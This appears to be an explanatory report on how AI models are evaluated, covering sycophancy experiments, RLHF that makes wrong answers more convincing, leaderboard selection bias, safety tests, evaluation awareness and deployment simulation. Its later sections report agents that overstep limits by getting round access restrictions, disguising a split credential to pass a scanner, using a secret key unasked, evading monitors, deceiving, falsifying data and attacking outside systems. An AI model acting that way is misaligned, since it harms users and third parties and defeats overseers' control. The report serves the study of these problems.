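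The other two experiments used four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. The effects were larger here. Flattery raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 62 per cent in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28 and 21 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

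Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest". A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would have picked the flattering one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so a participant who refused to apologise may have been right. The Reddit disputes avoid this problem only if the forum's verdicts were fair. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do just after reading the advice, not whether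 any friendships ended.

Still, the forum's verdicts can serve as a rough answer key. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models endorsed the writers' actions 51 per cent of the time. A company could run such a test before each release. Some of the verdicts would be arguable, but they would come from people with no stake in the quarrel.

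### Wrong answers that become more convincing

People who rate advice about a quarrel have no agreed answer to check it against. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval causes similar problems when answers are definitely right or wrong. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

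In the reading test, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on examples of their own. Wen and colleagues checked these verdicts against an answer key, paid the evaluators more for correct ones and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

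| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot ranking | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after the training, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model invented statistics or picked out misleading passages. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument, a flaw that had previously revealed many wrong answers. The generated programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a student thought of.

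When Wen and colleagues used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy did improve, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

In the first row, recognition fell from 59 per cent before the training (100 minus 41) to 35 per cent after it. A tester who measures recognition once, for example by planting errors, can't assume that the figure applies to the next model. If developers have trained that model to please the same kind of judge, the tester has to measure again, using the new model's own mistakes.

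The passages were about 5,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), far too long to read properly in three minutes. Someone who asks about their own contract has more time and a stronger reason to check. The models had about seven billion parameters, very few by today's standards. In the programming test, the reward came from two easy unit tests that imitated the students' habits, so that row shows the risk of answer keys that check too little as much as the risk of relying on human approval.

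### How votes become a ranking

The votes in the second row came from Chatbot Arena, a public website that has ranked models since 2023. A visitor types any question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair to a model that mostly faced strong opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score *s* that best explains all the votes together. On the usual scale, leaving ties aside,

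*P*(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64 per cent of its contests with B, and a lead of 17 points means about 52 per cent. The method can rank two models that have never competed directly if a chain of other contests connects them. It assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C. It also assumes that the contests behind each score are a fair sample.

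In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the site broke this last assumption by letting companies test unreleased versions in private and publish only the best one's score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. To demonstrate this, they entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies.

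Arena, as the site's operator now calls itself, replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from this kind of error. Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers let the versions differ, and put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

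A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models will on average score about 2.2 standard errors too high, or roughly 14 points. The bias grows with fewer votes. The margins in the test with two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 such copies would score about 21 points too high, enough to overtake several rivals.

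Versions of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that the 27 versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar they are. Their main audit covers a leaderboard that uses fixed answers instead of votes. Of 394 claims that one model beat the model ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before accounting for private testing, so rankings based on answer keys can be unreliable too.

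Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product. (Koyejo, who wrote *Compass and certificate*, is another co-author.) Singh and colleagues thought only a few companies knew they could test many versions, while Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

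Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. The new votes don't have the selection bias, but if the old votes stay in the calculation, the new ones reduce the bias without removing it. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the bias would remain.

Private testing also lets a company find the version people really do like best, and collecting more votes will not remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, and it is one if voters like what is good for them. Meta's entry in April 2025 gives reason to doubt that they do. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the Llama 4 model on its ranking was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Since April 2026, Arena has required companies that want a score ready at launch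 to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. This keeps the ranking accurate about which model people voted for, but the released model may still flatter its users.

Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has a commercial interest in expert judges, says it disagreed with 52 per cent of 500 votes it reviewed. Coin tosses would have produced about the same rate of disagreement if none of the votes were ties. This would be strong evidence against the votes if Surge AI's own judgements were reliable, but experts also disagree with one another.

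### What users notice first

On a Sunday, a mother with a screaming baby might ask the health service's assistant about a rash and get 900 accurate words that recommend a clinic that is closed that day and a cream she has just said she tried. A doctor marking the reply against a reference answer might give it full marks, but the mother would know at once that it was useless, because she needs a short answer, an open clinic and a treatment she hasn't tried.

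Users supply information that the writer of a test can't have. Singh and colleagues criticize the site but accept that people who bring new questions every day can reveal uses that a model's builders never imagined. Even after its mistake, OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People can also tell when a program won't start or a letter sounds nothing like them. They are much less reliable at noticing a wrong dose or, like the developers in METR's study, at judging their own speed.

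Users also helped to expose the problem with the GPT-4o update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they complained about the model's obsequiousness, which the offline tests had missed. Their complaints are consistent with the good A/B results, because an average can hide a minority. If 90 users out of 100 like a new version slightly more and ten find it creepy, the average may well rise. OpenAI would have learned more from those ten than from the average, provided that somebody read their comments. Many users had also used the previous version for months and could notice the change, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one model or reply.

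### Separating liking from benefit

Blinded comparison, in which people don't know who or what wrote a reply, removes the effect of reputation. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated identical text higher when they believed a person had written it. But the flattering replies changed their view of the quarrel just as much when they thought the author was an AI. Hiding the models' names, as Chatbot Arena does, is therefore not enough to guard against flattery.

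Waiting helps if the tester then measures how things turned out for the user. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that still measures whether users are pleased. People who felt flattered were more inclined to return, so a company that counted return visits after three months might reward flattery again. It would learn more by asking whether the user had made up with their sister, or whether the rash had cleared, and comparing the answers with those of people who used another version. Many users won't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest.

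Experts can give an answer sooner by reading a random sample of conversations without knowing which version produced them. Suppose that 5 per cent of the old assistant's conversations contain false reassurance and that an update doubles this to 10 per cent. By the formula used earlier for trials, doctors would need to read about 430 conversations from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, which would take a small team perhaps two weeks. The sample has to include conversations that users liked. The doctors also need enough time and the relevant facts, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators made mistakes despite their experience.

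Operators of rankings can add measures that don't depend on votes. Arena has launched a leaderboard that takes account of factual accuracy as well as preference. For agents, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it also records how often the commands they run fail. This failure rate is hard to improve with a pleasing style, but it misses mistakes such as a command that runs without error and deletes the wrong file.

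A tester can check for flattery with a metamorphic check, which here means describing the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side. If the assistant tells both people that they were entirely in the right, it has probably flattered at least one of them. Some quarrels are misunderstandings in which nobody did anything wrong, so a person should read the pairs before counting them as failures.

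## Whether safety tests predict behaviour after release

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the faulty GPT-4o update, but developers do test their models before release for more dangerous behaviour, such as helping somebody make a weapon, lying about their work or breaking into a computer without permission. Passing such a test means little unless the model also behaves well with real users.

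### What counts as safe behaviour

The simplest safety tests have an answer key. Testers collect requests that a model should refuse and count how often it complies. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on such a set, which included requests for hateful content and illicit advice. This method works well for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. However, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so testers also have to count how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

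For less obvious cases, developers write policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the flagship model the company released that September. It describes a policy that tells an agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before buying something. OpenAI gave its models deliberately confusing office tasks. Without the policy, Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4 per cent of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 18.8 per cent. With the policy, which users get by default, the figures were 3.0 and 8.0 per cent. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's in the test with the policy, which resembled the product.

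No policy can list everything that an agent with tools might do, so somebody has to judge some actions in context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which an agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found an improvement and published it as a pull request on the contest's GitHub page. The contest's instructions tell entrants to do this, so it would have been right for anybody else. But OpenAI had told this agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the agent spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

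A list of forbidden actions would not have caught this, because opening a pull request is not wrong in itself. Judging one action at a time can also fail. In another incident, a scanner stopped an agent from using a login credential, so the agent split the credential in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them later. A judge has to see the whole sequence to understand what the agent was doing.

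OpenAI uses another model to read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one grade 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The user had not clearly given permission to use the key. Reasonable users might disagree about that case, so this reference standard involves as much opinion as a panel of doctors does.

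### Knowing virology and making a virus

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could help someone do. Leading models have beaten human experts on several biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The questions are hard even for experts, who answered only 21.1 per cent correctly on the part of the test that doesn't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

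*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners at a laboratory bench. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

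The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). One more success in the first group would have made the rates practically equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

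The researchers therefore pooled the results of the five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74, or about a quarter fewer successes, and 2.62 (the credible interval). Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI than of the others reached the step. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain that difference.

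Virology benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to order the right ones. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

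Neither result settles how dangerous the models of 2026 are. The benchmark tests what a model knows, without a person using it. The participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, and most were undergraduates with four hours of training in how to use AI. A trained biologist might have got much more out of the same models, and 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for somebody acting alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A government worried about an epidemic also cares more about the rare person who succeeds than about the average participant.

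A larger trial would help, but by the formula used earlier for trials, detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate would take about 320 people in each group. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, and all of them would have to work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Tests of how a model tends to behave have a different problem. The model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers can look for this awareness in the chain of thought, where a model sometimes writes that a situation looks like a test. They can also ask a separate model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether awareness changes behaviour, because neither method shows this.

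OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment the company ran with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They edited a model's chain of thought, removing remarks about being tested in some cases and adding them in others. The model deceived more often when they removed the remarks and less often when they added them.

OpenAI and Apollo trained models to reason about a set of written rules against deception before acting. In tests that differed from the training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, meaning that it deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI points out that it measured the two rates in different ways, so the reductions aren't directly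 comparable. It doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the training also made the models more aware of being tested, which would improve their results mainly in situations that look like tests.

Suppose a model deceives people 10 per cent of the time when it treats a situation as real and 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the test cases, testers will measure a deception rate of 5.5 per cent. If the next version suspects 90 per cent of them, the measured rate will fall to 1.9 per cent. Users seldom give a model reason to suspect a test, so it will still deceive them nearly 10 per cent of the time.

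A model's awareness that it is being tested can rise even when nobody is training it to behave well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, reports that awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run intended to improve capabilities. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness in 14 per cent of samples that it was being tested for alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). At one setting for how long the model reasons, Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7 per cent from GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6 per cent. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 is fairly direct, but the earlier figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

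These figures count only awareness that a model puts into words. As Transformer points out, Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so its true rate may be higher. Williams and colleagues used the other method, asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort that model's transcripts. It classified 99 to 100 per cent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as questions written like an exam. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. On the study's ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.2 never mentioned in its reasoning that somebody might be testing its alignment, but on a set of tests for scheming it did so 26.8 per cent of the time.

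A good test result can be almost useless if the model is highly aware that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that bad data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the rate in that test is very probably below 0.015 per cent. But according to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because its awareness was so high and Apollo had only three days for testing. The forum post *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* mentions that Apollo had the same difficulty with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

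*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another forum post, extends this doubt to one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never attacked it. The post objects that Astra might have been faking good behaviour. That is possible, and OpenAI accepts that a rate of zero in this test doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere. But Sol also reasoned about how OpenAI had constructed the trap and still attacked in more than half of the runs, so suspicion of being tested may not be enough to explain why Astra didn't.

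### Replaying old conversations

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of conversations that users had with the previous model.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
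5. After release, count the same kinds in the new model's real conversations and compare.

The last step is the most valuable, because it makes a safety test a forecast that can turn out wrong. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and they removed identifying information.

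The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise than ordinary tests. The model that sorted transcripts classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven, about as good as chance. The simulation's predictions of the rates themselves were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

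For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with a simple guess that every rate would match the previous model's. The simulation's forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 but no more accurate overall. Many rates had hardly changed, so the simple guess was hard to improve on.

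Williams and colleagues also report that where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than a guess of no change in 8 cases out of 11. This comparison favours the simulation because a guess of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every one of those cases, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A developer could still use the simulation as a warning of large changes if it accepts some false alarms.

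The largest error was in predicting calculator hacking, the pretended web searches mentioned earlier. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator and compared the results with its replies in actual use. Most of the error came from differences between the simulator and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. They say they have since fixed the difference they think was mainly responsible. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but this still needs to be checked.

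For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate also changed more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next, so even an accurate forecast can soon be out of date. OpenAI sometimes changed a model's standing instructions after release, which may explain part of the variation within a model's time in use.

### What the old conversations leave out

A sample of past conversations misses very rare failures, and it can't contain requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them. If the health service's assistant becomes able to read photographs, patients will start sending pictures of their rashes, and last winter's messages won't show how it responds to them. OpenAI therefore recommends simulation for common problems and, for rare, severe ones, tests that deliberately provoke a model.

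Outside testers have another difficulty, because developers usually can't share their users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside tester could still use such forecasts to learn, for example, which kinds of misbehaviour are fairly common, but the developer has the best evidence about its own model.

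Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because the simulation has to keep track of what their actions change. If an agent deletes a file, the file should be missing the next time the agent looks. But letting an unreleased model delete real files could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead gives another model a copy of the original code and has it invent plausible responses from the agent's tools. In an early trial of the complete method, a judge did no better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones.

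OpenAI used this method on Astra before its release, replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the true reduction is probably between 30 and 70 per cent. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

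This simulation was easier to recognise as a test than the ChatGPT one. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, against 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks in which Astra's awareness didn't appear in its reasoning. OpenAI treats the result as an additional sign of how Astra will behave inside the company, where the tasks came from, not as a measure of its safety with the public.

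### Limited use and a cancelled release

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both testing AI systems before release and monitoring them in use. Early that summer, it let some staff use a model that can work alone for very long periods. According to its July post, it found failures that its existing tests had missed, including the cases in which one agent published its contest result and another split the credential. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can stop a session. It then restored limited access.

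OpenAI says improving the model's results on the new tests also made the model behave more safely in use, but published no figures to support this. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. However, OpenAI had designed the monitor with those failures in mind, so this is only weak evidence that it will catch different ones.

Limited use also works as a test only if somebody notices the failures, and OpenAI relies heavily on models that read the chain of thought to catch them. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. A pilot with no reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence for a model like Astra than for one whose reasoning is easier to follow.

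In September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it did so because the model exceeded its permitted scope and did not always report accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Persistence may be part of the problem, since a model that gives up easily has fewer chances to look for a way around a restriction.

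The decision shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result even when doing so is expensive. It can't show that the tests predicted behaviour correctly, because the public never used the model. But a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so if it misbehaves anyway, it will probably do so in use too.

### When a test reaches real systems

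That argument fails if a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this possibility when testing GPT-6 Astra. After models had attacked real open-source software projects, UK AISI built a simulation in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise and seems to have been given internet access by accident. Other models generated everything the agent saw, so it could not reach any real system. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked simulated projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs, it invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

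In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the whole situation was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the test overstates how dangerous it is. But UK AISI points to earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly stated that part of their surroundings was simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. A model that attacks targets it judges to be fake could harm real ones by making the same mistake. UK AISI is running further experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicions affect its actions.

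A tester could reduce this uncertainty by giving agents real tools and a real internet connection, but the test can then do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other systems that OpenAI's agents broke into or targeted, including Australia's public health insurance system and American government websites. Their operators had not agreed to take part in a test.

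An agent can more easily recognise a test that uses simulated tools. Limited use by a company's own staff is more realistic but riskier, because the agent could reach real systems. The agent in the training contest got past its restrictions in an hour, whereas earlier models had given up. Testers therefore have to check the restrictions again with each new model.
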